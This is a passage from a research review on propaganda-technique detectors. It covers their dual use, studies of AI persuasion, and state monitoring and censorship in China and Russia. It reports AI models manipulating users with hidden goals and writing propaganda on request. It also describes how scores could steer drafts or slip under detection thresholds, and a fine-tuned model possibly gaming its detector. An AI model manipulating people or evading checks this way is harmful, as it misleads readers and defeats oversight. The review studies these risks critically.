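The experiments on warnings assume that readers or platforms run the detector, but the people who write manipulative posts can run it too. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, describe a tool that scores the persuasion strategies in an argument, and they acknowledge that others could misuse such work to optimise manipulative messages. The argument behind this concern has four steps:

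1. A detector gives a text a score, such as 0.9 for appeal to fear.
2. The score can guide a writer. A program can use it to choose between drafts, or to train a language model to write texts that score higher.
3. A manipulator can therefore raise the score to get more fear appeals, or lower it to escape notice.
4. The resulting posts change more minds, or change just as many without setting off the detector.

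Researchers have good evidence that detector scores can guide a writer, but much less evidence that posts with higher manipulation scores change more minds.

### Training a model to write less propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, published in March 2026, Julia Jose, Ritik Roongta and Rachel Greenstadt used detectors to study AI-written propaganda and to help train a model to write less of it. One detector classifies whether a whole article is propaganda, with an F1 of 0.98. Six others each detect a single technique in a sentence, with an average F1 of 0.82. When the researchers tried to detect exact phrases instead, F1 was only 0.30.

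They took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had three language models write about them, once as propaganda and once as ordinary articles. The table shows how many of the results the detector classed as propaganda:

| Model | Asked for propaganda | Asked for an ordinary article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |

Three people labelled 200 of Llama's articles, and the detector's labels closely matched each person's (kappa 0.86 to 0.97). The technique detectors found about four times as many appeals to fear in GPT-4o's text as in text by human propagandists. That figure is less certain, because the fear detector did not reliably distinguish fear appeals from factual reports about danger.

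GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write the propaganda. But a standing instruction not to produce propaganda had almost no effect on GPT-4o, and the detector still classed 99% of its articles as propaganda.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles that made the same claim, one as propaganda and one without it. People had written one article in each pair and Llama had written the other. The detector's role was to sort the human-written articles into the two kinds. The researchers compared three methods:

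- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the acceptable articles.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the acceptable article over the propaganda in each pair.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once.

They asked each version to write propaganda about 250 new claims:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
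|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The same detector was used to sort the training articles and evaluate the results, so the model might have learned to evade the detector without avoiding propaganda. A human check makes this unlikely for ORPO. Two people rated 50 articles from the ORPO-trained model without knowing which model had written them. One found no propaganda in 49, and the other found none in any of the 50.

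### Could the training work in reverse?

These training methods make a model more likely to produce whatever kind of article the developer has labelled as preferred, and a developer could label propaganda as preferred. *When Agents Persuade* shows that fine-tuning can greatly reduce how much propaganda a model writes, but neither it nor the other studies discussed below test how much fine-tuning could increase the amount.

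Reversed training could hardly make GPT-4o or Mistral produce propaganda more often, since this detector already classified their output as propaganda 99% of the time when they were simply asked for it. It could still increase the number of techniques in each article. It might also make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse, though somebody who wants propaganda can use a model that doesn't refuse.

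A model trained to raise a score may also learn the detector's mistakes. The flag-waving detector in the study reacts to phrases such as "our state" and "our community" in any context. For example, it flagged a sentence by someone who was thankful to be safe after an earthquake and was praying for the state. A model could raise its flag-waving score by repeating such phrases without making its articles more manipulative.

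### More manipulative cues, but not always more effect

Adding manipulative techniques to a text makes it more effective only if those techniques work on readers. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with mostly one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

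In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Among participants who initially leaned against the promoted option, the table shows the percentage who switched sides, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Model told to use manipulative cues | Model given only the goal | Cards |
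|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, more than three times as many replies contained manipulative cues, but the difference in how many people switched sides could have been due to chance. The same was true on finance. On health, the manipulative instructions clearly made the model better at getting people to switch sides. They also helped it strengthen the views of people who already leaned its way on finance and health, but not on policy.

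It is unclear whether the cues caused these differences. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their counting method only on that topic. The other version of the model was instructed not to deceive, which may also have made it less persuasive. On health, participants rated it as less knowledgeable than the manipulative version (2.8 versus 3.3 out of 5).

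The researchers also examined whether particular cues were associated with changes in belief or behaviour. People were less likely to move towards the model's position, or to act on it, if the conversation included appeals to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to change if the model attributed bad qualities to another group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them, such as the news media. Appeals to fear were among the model's most common cues, so a program that counted manipulative cues would have given high scores to some fairly unsuccessful conversations.

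These are correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of relationships they tested. They also corrected their first results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting, so the appeals could be a sign of failure rather than its cause. The study defined an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, so the result doesn't apply to honest warnings like those in most health campaigns.

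The cue counts came from a language model acting as a judge. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, its accuracy was 95%, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94. On harder cases, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy was only 57% and its precision 0.70, measured against two human raters' judgments.

Experts who labelled a small number of the hard cases agreed more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with ordinary raters (−0.05). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captures manipulation more consistently than ordinary raters do, but 0.15 is barely better than chance. Unreliable counts tend to hide real relationships, so the study can't rule out that manipulative cues work. It does show that someone couldn't count on changing more minds by raising a fear score.

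### What made chatbots more persuasive

The best evidence on what changes people's minds comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random.

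Providing facts and evidence was the most successful strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from persuasion research, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic conversation about personal experience.

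Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-filled conversations may have contributed.

A claim counts as "factual" here if somebody could check it, whether or not it was true. When GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

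Most technique detectors aren't designed to recognise persuasion through statistics. A calm list of figures may contain none of the techniques they detect, even if the figures are wrong or selective.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models more persuasive with data from earlier conversations. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. They had more success with a program, trained on 56,283 conversations, that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the program picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

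This made the open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smallest one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The share of accurate claims from the Llama models fell by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average share.

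The effects would probably be smaller for posts and articles. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

### Detecting techniques and predicting effects

The program that chose the replies was a predictor of effect, which estimates how much a text will change someone's mind, whatever techniques it uses. A detector of techniques estimates only whether a text contains a particular technique.

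*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of tool on the same conversations. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In most conversations, the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the person dependent on it, or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

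| Tool | Correlation with belief change |
|---|---|
| Three yes-or-no detectors of manipulation | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| A rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.14 |
| Four language models asked to predict the person's new rating | 0.38 to 0.46 |

The yes-or-no detectors did not help identify which conversations had changed people's minds the most. They may still have detected manipulation, because an attempt at manipulation can fail. Two of them also came from research on courtroom transcripts and film dialogue, which are very different from these conversations.

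The comparison somewhat favours the predictors. They were given the statement and the person's starting rating, while the detectors had only the conversation. The researchers compared the detectors' results with only the size of each change in rating, but the predictors' results with its size and direction. The predictors also had the participants' replies, which may have shown when somebody had begun to agree. Predicting the effect of a post that nobody has read yet is harder, because there are no replies to use.

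Even with these advantages, the predictions were rough. The best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of about 20 points (root mean squared error). A program that always predicted the average change would have had an error of about 22.

A rough predictor can still be useful to someone who has many drafts to choose from. Suppose a manipulator has 12 drafts and publishes the one with the highest score. If the scores and the drafts' real effects both follow bell curves, the expected gain over a randomly chosen draft is:

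gain = 1.63 × *r* × *s*

*r* is the correlation between score and effect, *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' effects, and 1.63 is how many standard deviations the highest of 12 random values lies above the average. If *s* is 3 points, a detector with a correlation of 0.04 would add 0.2 points, while a predictor with a correlation of 0.46 would add 2.2. Shen and colleagues measured correlations across conversations with different people, so the real gain from choosing between drafts for the same reader could be quite different.

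A developer can also use a detector to predict which text will persuade people, by combining its scores with data on what has persuaded them. Labruna and colleagues used a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Five language models rated how persuasively each reply used the six groups of techniques on the 2023 list. When the researchers compared a successful and an unsuccessful reply to the same post, the successful one had the higher average rating in 61% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

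A small network trained on examples of successful replies raised this to 61% to 65%, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one of the five models. Asking the models how persuasive a reply was, given the original post, gave 59% to 62%. The ratings by technique therefore contain some information about what works, but they add little to a general judgement of persuasiveness. They also measure how well a reply uses each technique, which is more informative than a label showing only that the technique is present.

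A manipulator who wants to optimise persuasion also has to decide how to measure it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared 15 language models on nine automated tests of persuasiveness. The tasks ranged from arguing for a political opinion to playing a con artist who asks for money. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25.

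The five tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), but the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed (0.03). This is partly because some models refuse certain manipulative tasks. For instance, in 64% of the paragraphs where GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to defend a false claim, it corrected the claim instead. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model can therefore score low because it refuses to manipulate, even if it would be good at it.

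All the readers and judges in these tests were language models, so the results don't show which model would persuade people best. They do suggest that a message optimised for one automated test may not do well on another.

A predictor of effect is riskier than a technique detector. It doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption that more fear or loaded language means more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown with real people that it can make a chatbot more persuasive. But it is harder to build, because it needs data on how thousands of people changed their minds, while a technique detector needs only labelled texts.

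### Lowering the score to escape notice

Someone trying to avoid detection has an easier goal than making a post more persuasive, because the changes only have to weaken the post less than being flagged by a platform would. The fine-tuned Llama model learned to produce low-scoring articles, but human readers found almost no propaganda in them. A successful evader would have to lower the score while keeping the manipulation.

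The tests by Modzelewski and colleagues, in which detectors missed more of the persuasion in subtly rewritten texts, come closer to this. The models rewrote the texts from a simple instruction, without access to a detector. A detector might have helped them by showing which drafts still needed work, but the study didn't test that, or measure whether the subtle versions changed anyone's mind.

The way an organisation sets up its detector can make evasion easier. In *When Agents Persuade*, the technique detectors flagged a sentence only if their confidence was at least 90%. A manipulator who knew this threshold would only have to get each sentence just below it. A platform can respond by changing its threshold or combining several detectors, so a post that gets past a public detector may not get past the one the platform uses.

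### Whether to publish detectors

The main argument for publishing a technique detector is that outsiders can then check it. They can swap the names of political parties in a sentence to see whether the result changes, measure how often the detector flags true health warnings, and report the mistakes. Publication also lets newsrooms and readers use the detector without depending on a large platform. It gives propagandists little new help, since several models already write propaganda on request.

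The main argument against publishing a detector is that evaders can then test as many drafts as they like in private. A platform can notice an account that keeps submitting slightly different versions of the same post, but it can't see what people do with a copy of the detector on their own computers. Governments can also use a published detector for surveillance or censorship.

In a 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, researchers rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for generating text, where they mentioned manipulation and crime, and 2.8 for extracting information from text, where they mentioned surveillance and censorship. Propaganda detection is closer to extracting information, but a detector can help with generating text if someone uses it to choose between drafts. The survey was small, so the averages for individual fields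 are rough.

Respondents thought about misuse mostly when choosing an idea or writing a paper, and less often after submitting it. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once the program or dataset exists. They propose a short checklist on dual use that conferences could add to their existing ethics forms. Researchers may need such help, as only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about their institutions' support. About 23% tried to prevent misuse by choosing tasks they considered safe, but didn't explain how they identified them.

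Kaffee and colleagues also review an older debate about "forbidden knowledge", or research too dangerous to share. One side proposes different levels of access depending on the danger. On the other side, Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope object that bans on research are unenforceable across borders, that laws soon become outdated, and that people may use them to protect narrow interests. It is also hard to predict which discoveries will be harmful. These objections are strongest against a complete ban. Restricting access to a particular program or dataset is more practical, but it also keeps out people with good reasons to use it.

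More recent studies have made different choices about what to release. *When Agents Persuade* prints its prompts but offers its fine-tuning data only on request, and argues that its tests were too simple to be of much help to malicious actors. Hackenburg and colleagues made all their code and replication materials public, and Shen and colleagues released their conversations along with the changes in belief. Such data lets other researchers check the findings, but someone could also use it to build a model that predicts how much a text will change beliefs.

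The evidence supports treating the two tools differently. Developers have good reason to publish technique detectors along with their error rates, because outside testing has clear benefits and the detectors seem to give manipulators little help. Predictors trained on people's real changes of mind, and the data behind them, warrant more caution. But Shen and colleagues propose that safety work should move from detecting manipulative tactics to "belief impact auditing", which measures how much a model changes what people believe. Automating such audits would require better predictors of effect. Developers could let outside auditors use a predictor to test a chatbot without giving them a copy of the predictor, which would make it harder for anyone to train a more persuasive model with it.

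## Evidence of use for monitoring, influence and censorship

Laboratory studies can show that a detector's scores could guide a propagandist, but not that any propagandist uses them. Evidence of real use comes from published texts, leaked files, official statements and company reports, which vary widely in strength. An article published by a campaign is direct evidence of what the campaign did, while an internal sales pitch is only evidence of what a company wanted a customer to believe. Outsiders can rarely check a regulator's claims about its own software.

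The evidence also covers sentiment monitoring, which estimates whether posts are positive or negative about something, and profiling, which collects information about particular people. Both types of software are easy to confuse with propaganda detectors. There is plenty of evidence that governments and their contractors use sentiment monitoring and profiling, but very little that they use propaganda detection. The clearest case of someone running a technique detector on live posts is still the study of Telegram channels by Texty, a newsroom.

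### A campaign reconstructed from its articles

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads invented or slanted stories, largely through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. Viginum, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, reported on CopyCop's French sites in 2025, as did Insikt Group, a research team at the security company Recorded Future. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the French press group Ouest-France, published in the same twelve months.

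| | Campaign | Ouest-France |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences with a quotation | 11% | 32% |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | 10% | 2.5% |

The subjectivity and objectivity scores come from VAGO, a program that checks text against a list of vague and opinionated words and counts names and other factual details. The campaign's articles were also more negative. One blamed President Macron's government for worsening an already critical economy by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

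These measures can't identify propaganda by themselves. The two collections differ in who or what wrote them, in their purpose and in the type of outlet, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. An honest but opinionated blog with few quotations might well have similar scores.

Much stronger evidence came from an article about Jeffrey Epstein in which the campaign had carelessly left the language model's checklist of how it had followed ten instructions. According to the checklist, the model had rewritten an existing article in French and removed all references to other media. It had also condemned Macron, Ukraine's President Zelensky and the Ukrainian military leadership, and written positively about Putin. The instruction to focus on France's economic problems didn't fit the original article, but the model had added some economic criticism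 anyway.

The researchers had another language model search the whole collection for similar leftovers. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments about the writing model's task or source, 81 (mostly on one site) contained a claim to be an expert of some sort, and 42 contained stray English. These counts are approximate, because the researchers didn't test the search against human labels. Some of the English is also weak evidence of AI use. For example, an invitation to get the latest posts by email could have come from a website's standard sign-up box.

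Icard and colleagues conclude that the campaign systematically applied a fixed set of instructions. This is an inference, because the complete set appears in only one article, but the other articles are consistent with the instructions. For example, a ban on mentioning other media would help explain why those articles quote so few people.

The researchers also tried to identify the model that wrote the articles. Their method relies on language models' tendency to change AI-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. Three models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which Insikt Group had suspected, changed the campaign's articles less than those from Ouest-France. But the difference was largest for a Mistral model that nobody had suspected, so the test can't identify Llama as the source.

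The study shows that analysing texts can help expose an influence campaign, but it provides little evidence about propaganda detectors. Icard and colleagues noticed exaggeration and appeals to fear in many of the articles but didn't count them. They also didn't measure how many people read or believed the articles. The operators simply told a model whom to condemn, and nothing in their leaked instructions suggests that they used a detector to improve their drafts.

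### A free tool for scoring emotions

MORES, an EU-funded research project on emotions in politics, offers a free public tool, MORES Pulse, that scores the emotions in a text. At its launch in September 2025, the tool covered anger, fear, disgust, sadness and joy, and an update later added pride (MORES, 2026). It works in seven languages, including English, French and Hungarian, and gives a confidence score for each sentence and for the whole text. Native-speaking researchers trained and checked the models using thousands of sentences from parliamentary texts and social media.

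The project's researchers have used Pulse to study political communication, and they also intend it for journalists, civil society groups and political decision-makers. MORES stresses that the tool, unlike many commercial models, gives the same result every time. This consistency matters for research but does not show that the results are accurate, and the announcement gives no error rates.

Pulse measures emotional tone and doesn't judge whether a text is manipulative. A journalist could use it to check whether a party's posts have become angrier since the last election. The party could use it to make its next post angrier, and a government could download the models and sort citizens' posts by anger. No evidence has emerged of either of these last two uses. MORES would have difficulty detecting them because the tool requires no registration and keeps no record of what people submit. This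 privacy protects propagandists as well as journalists working on sensitive stories.

### GoLaxy and the business of watching opinion

The most detailed documents on a company that combines monitoring with influence come from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The New York Times reported on the leaked files in August 2025, and Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, have put them online for others to examine. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the 399 pages by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. Some of the findings are much better established than others:

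| What the documents or researchers describe | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A weekly report on Taiwanese opinion, covering 634,448 online items shortly before the January 2024 elections | GoLaxy monitored public debate |
| 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians, and a record of each party's attitude towards China | GoLaxy profiled people and parties |
| A project to sort people in the news into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective" | GoLaxy planned to target people by their political stance |
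| A pitch for GoPro, a system with hundreds of automated accounts that post and comment | GoLaxy claimed to be able to run such a network |
| Four social media accounts that Doublethink Lab confidently attributes to GoLaxy | GoLaxy probably ran at least a few accounts |

The clients named in the files include China's internet regulator and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company.

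Ohlberg's report for the German Marshall Fund, *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), gives reasons to doubt the pitch. The accounts researchers found were at an early stage and didn't seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating convincing fake people on Facebook. Most systems in the industry still depend on human operators, and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing.

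GoLaxy's older business is monitoring opinion within China. A 2016 central government directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbursts of public criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now routinely buy software that warns them when complaints about them begin to spread. GoLaxy was advertising such a system by 2009, using the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis it could help manage. Sanlu's infant formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical, and made many babies ill, so the angry and frightened posts about it were accurate warnings. A system built to contain public anger would have treated those posts as a problem.

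GoLaxy tracks who is talking, what they think of China and which subjects are gaining attention. This is useful for influence operations, but neither Ohlberg nor The Online Citizen describes the company using a detector to find propaganda techniques or to make its own posts more manipulative. Their accounts are therefore not evidence that tools like Prta or ExTax have helped anyone run such an operation.

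AI companies can also find evidence in what users type into their models. A threat report by OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who sought help with a status report on covert influence operations. The status report mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The operators also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers to write content and to monitor and profile people. OpenAI has direct evidence of the request, but the figure of 300 comes from the user. The company also can't see what people do with models on their own computers, where a careful operator would presumably do the most sensitive work.

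### Russian monitoring systems

Leaked files also describe plans for automated monitoring in Russia. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) reports that a body under the communications regulator Roskomnadzor was developing Vepr ("boar"), a system to find "points of information tension". IStories says the regulator's staff use this phrase for events that could cause a public outcry. The staff were already compiling reports on how people reacted to Putin's appearances, with counts of negative publications and quotations from mocking posts.

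The plans for Vepr were more ambitious. The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* lists its planned functions as predicting protests, publishing automatic denials, blocking content and passing data to the authorities. The system was supposed to be in service by the end of 2024, but The Bell expected the developers to miss that deadline. Vepr now seems to be in some use, since www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026) mentions it among the systems that help Roskomnadzor search for banned material, but that doesn't show that it can predict protests.

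The same article cites Roskomnadzor's head, Andrei Lipov, as saying that AI has cut the time needed to find problematic content from 48 hours to 6. Outsiders can't check this claim. The regulator blocked 1.289 million pages in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to its own figures, reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026). The total includes 155,600 cases of child pornography, but also 170,300 of LGBTQ+ content and more than 93,000 of material on getting around internet restrictions. These figures don't show how much of the material AI found. Most of the categories also concern a page's subject, so a detector of emotional appeals would be little help in finding such pages.

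Russia's security service, the FSB, also wanted an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with restricted databases so officers could look up people and events. Drawing on another leak, Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026) report in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* that the contractor never delivered a working system.

### The leaked Chinese dataset

In early 2025, the newsletter writer Marc Hofer found hundreds of gigabytes of Chinese articles on an unsecured server. Many news reports described the files as training material for an AI censor. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) examined a small part of the files. Each article came with the same prompt, which told a language model to act as a careful data annotator for "public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. The stated aim was to filter information for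 public opinion monitoring.

Most of the categories sound harmless, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority are military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments include "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", which cover most of what citizens complain about. One article in the collection advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

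The prompt worked when China Media Project gave it to Baidu's chatbot with an article. The chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read. The prompt clearly serves monitoring, but it doesn't tell the model to delete anything, and the classification seems to depend on an article's subject, regardless of its accuracy. The labels could be used to train a censorship model, alert officials or compile reports.

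Nobody has established who made the dataset. China Media Project says the dataset "strongly suggests" that Baidu is automating work once done by human reviewers, but acknowledges that it couldn't confirm Baidu as the source. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025), which puts the collection at 133,000 items, also says its exact origin is unknown. The files are good evidence that someone used a language model to sort politically sensitive articles for monitoring, but they don't establish that the Chinese government uses this particular system to censor posts.

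Censorship is better documented, but it often doesn't require a language model. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality that a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague after microphones caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing longer lifespans in September 2025. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, and another user who tested the phrase got the same result. A list of banned phrases could have blocked both messages.

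Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that an "authoritarian data problem" has kept AI from replacing human censors. When people are afraid to criticise the government, they write fewer critical posts for a model to learn from, and they put their criticism in puns and code words that aren't in its training data. Platforms therefore use AI for a first scan and leave ambiguous cases to people. Importing posts from foreign platforms doesn't help much, since people there have less reason to use code words.

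### How "promoting anxiety" can cover complaint

On 22 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against the malicious incitement of negative emotions. Wang (2025), in *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’*, lists its four targets:

- inciting extreme antagonism between groups
- promoting fear and anxiety
- stoking online violence and hostility
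- excessively amplifying pessimism and negativity

Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* reports that the campaign's official aim was to make the internet more civil and rational. Some of its targets, such as fraud and online abuse, would worry regulators anywhere. But The Independent's *China censors negative online content and ‘sensational conspiracy theories’* reports that it also covered pessimistic comments on the slowing economy. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) lists complaints about family trauma and mockery of strange bosses as further targets.

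To see how the wording can cover ordinary complaint, take an invented post by a recent graduate:

> I have sent out 300 applications and had two interviews. Everyone in my class is in the same position. If you graduate in June, start worrying now.

Even if the post is true and useful to next year's graduates, it promotes anxiety, and accuracy is no defence because the category concerns how a post makes people feel. Officials decide what "malicious" and "excessive" mean, so those words give the writer little protection. Thousands of similar posts from graduates would together amount to criticism of economic policy, even if none mentioned the government.

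On the first day of the campaign, the education influencer Zhang Xuefeng, who had 65 million followers across the major platforms, lost all his accounts. Zhang had often talked about how hard it is for graduates to find jobs. The authorities gave no reason, so Wang can only infer that these comments were the cause. The accounts came back a month later, and in his first livestream afterward, he told viewers that every university subject had great potential.

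Vague rules also encourage platforms to delete too much. Suppose a detector gives a post a probability *p* of breaking the rules. Let *m* be the cost to the platform of leaving up a post that does break them, and *w* the cost of deleting one that doesn't. Deleting the post is cheaper when:

p > w / (w + m)

If the regulator punishes missed posts but nobody punishes wrongful deletions, *m* might be 19 times as large as *w*. The platform would then save money by deleting any post with more than a 5% chance of breaking the rules. A more accurate detector would reduce wrongful deletions, but the platform would still have little reason to avoid the rest. Wang reports that platforms responded to the campaign by deleting or hiding posts indiscriminately. According to China Media Project, such campaigns are meant to spread fear among platforms and journalists, because people who can't see where the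 limits are will censor themselves.

None of these accounts shows that platforms used a propaganda detector to enforce the campaign, but there is a danger that they easily could. Someone looking for posts "promoting fear and anxiety" could start with ExTax's labels for fear and anxiety, both of which the graduate's post would probably get.

### One method for censors and their critics

*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the phrases in a text that lead to a particular outcome. The researchers tested it on 28,386 posts about Covid-19 written in February 2020 on the Chinese platform Weibo. The outcome was whether content-review software sold by Baidu gave a post a censorship probability of 1, which it does only when the post contains something on Baidu's blacklist. The software also returns the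 banned phrase, so the researchers could check the phrases their method found.

The method works as follows:

1. A small version of BERT turns each post into numbers.
2. A set of filters slides over the post, looking at five or seven characters at a time. Each filter learns to respond to a particular kind of phrase.
3. The program keeps each filter's strongest response in the post and uses these responses to predict whether Baidu's software will flag it.
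4. The researchers read the phrases that each important filter responds to most strongly, and work out what they have in common.

The predictions were right for 87% of new posts. The filters also recovered at least five of the most common banned phrases, including "Wuhan virus", which accounted for about 24% of the flagged posts, and "Jiang Chaoliang", the name of the Communist Party chief in the province where the outbreak began. An older method based on topics didn't clearly identify any of the banned phrases, and one based on individual words and short phrases found three.

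The method works for a blacklist, but this was an easier task than exposing real censorship because a fixed list determined every outcome. Human censors are less consistent, and a post that the software flags may have stayed up on Weibo.

Ayers and colleagues point out that a censor could also use the method. A government with human censors could train the model on their decisions, extract the phrases that got posts deleted and add them to an automatic blacklist. Outsiders who have both deleted and surviving posts can follow the same steps to reveal what the government is hiding.

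The researchers decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risk, partly because other tools could serve the same purpose. This seems reasonable, since censors already know their own rules and mainly gain efficiency, while outsiders may learn something they could not otherwise find out. The balance would be different for a method that helped censors recognise code words, because the public would lose its main way around the blacklist.

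### The dispute over publicly funded detection

Critics in democracies argue that governments shouldn't pay for such tools. In February 2024, the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives accused the National Science Foundation of paying universities to develop AI tools for censoring speech on a large scale. One of its examples was WiseDex, a University of Michigan project to help platforms identify misinformation. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, saying it would not support work that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech.

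The US Constitution prevents the government from censoring most political speech. The critics' main argument is that a government could get a similar result by funding a tool that labels such speech and leaving platforms to act on the labels. This argument doesn't depend on any particular post being removed. The labels might also be biased, since tests with politicians' names have shown that language models can judge the same sentence differently depending on whom it is about.

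Researchers reply that a label adds information and leaves the post up, so readers can still make up their own minds. People who build detectors usually don't control platforms, and public funding can make a tool more open to inspection than one a company develops privately. Cancelling research because someone disapproves of its conclusions also restricts speech.

A grant to build a detector isn't evidence that anyone has censored a post, as some critics claim, but they are right that labels can limit a post's reach. In the trial by Jose and colleagues, people were much less willing to share labelled posts. A platform can also use the same label to show a post to fewer people without telling anyone. A tool that readers run on their own screens lets them decide what to do about a labelled post. A publicly funded label that platforms apply automatically is harder to defend, especially if the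 post's author can't see it or appeal.

### What EU law requires

European law deals with manipulative AI and with platforms' decisions separately. The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, but the ban is narrow. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
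- It thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An article that appeals to fear doesn't meet these conditions just because AI wrote it. Even for the CopyCop sites, a regulator would have to show that the articles changed people's decisions, or were meant to, and that significant harm was likely. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could exclude some of the most worrying uses.

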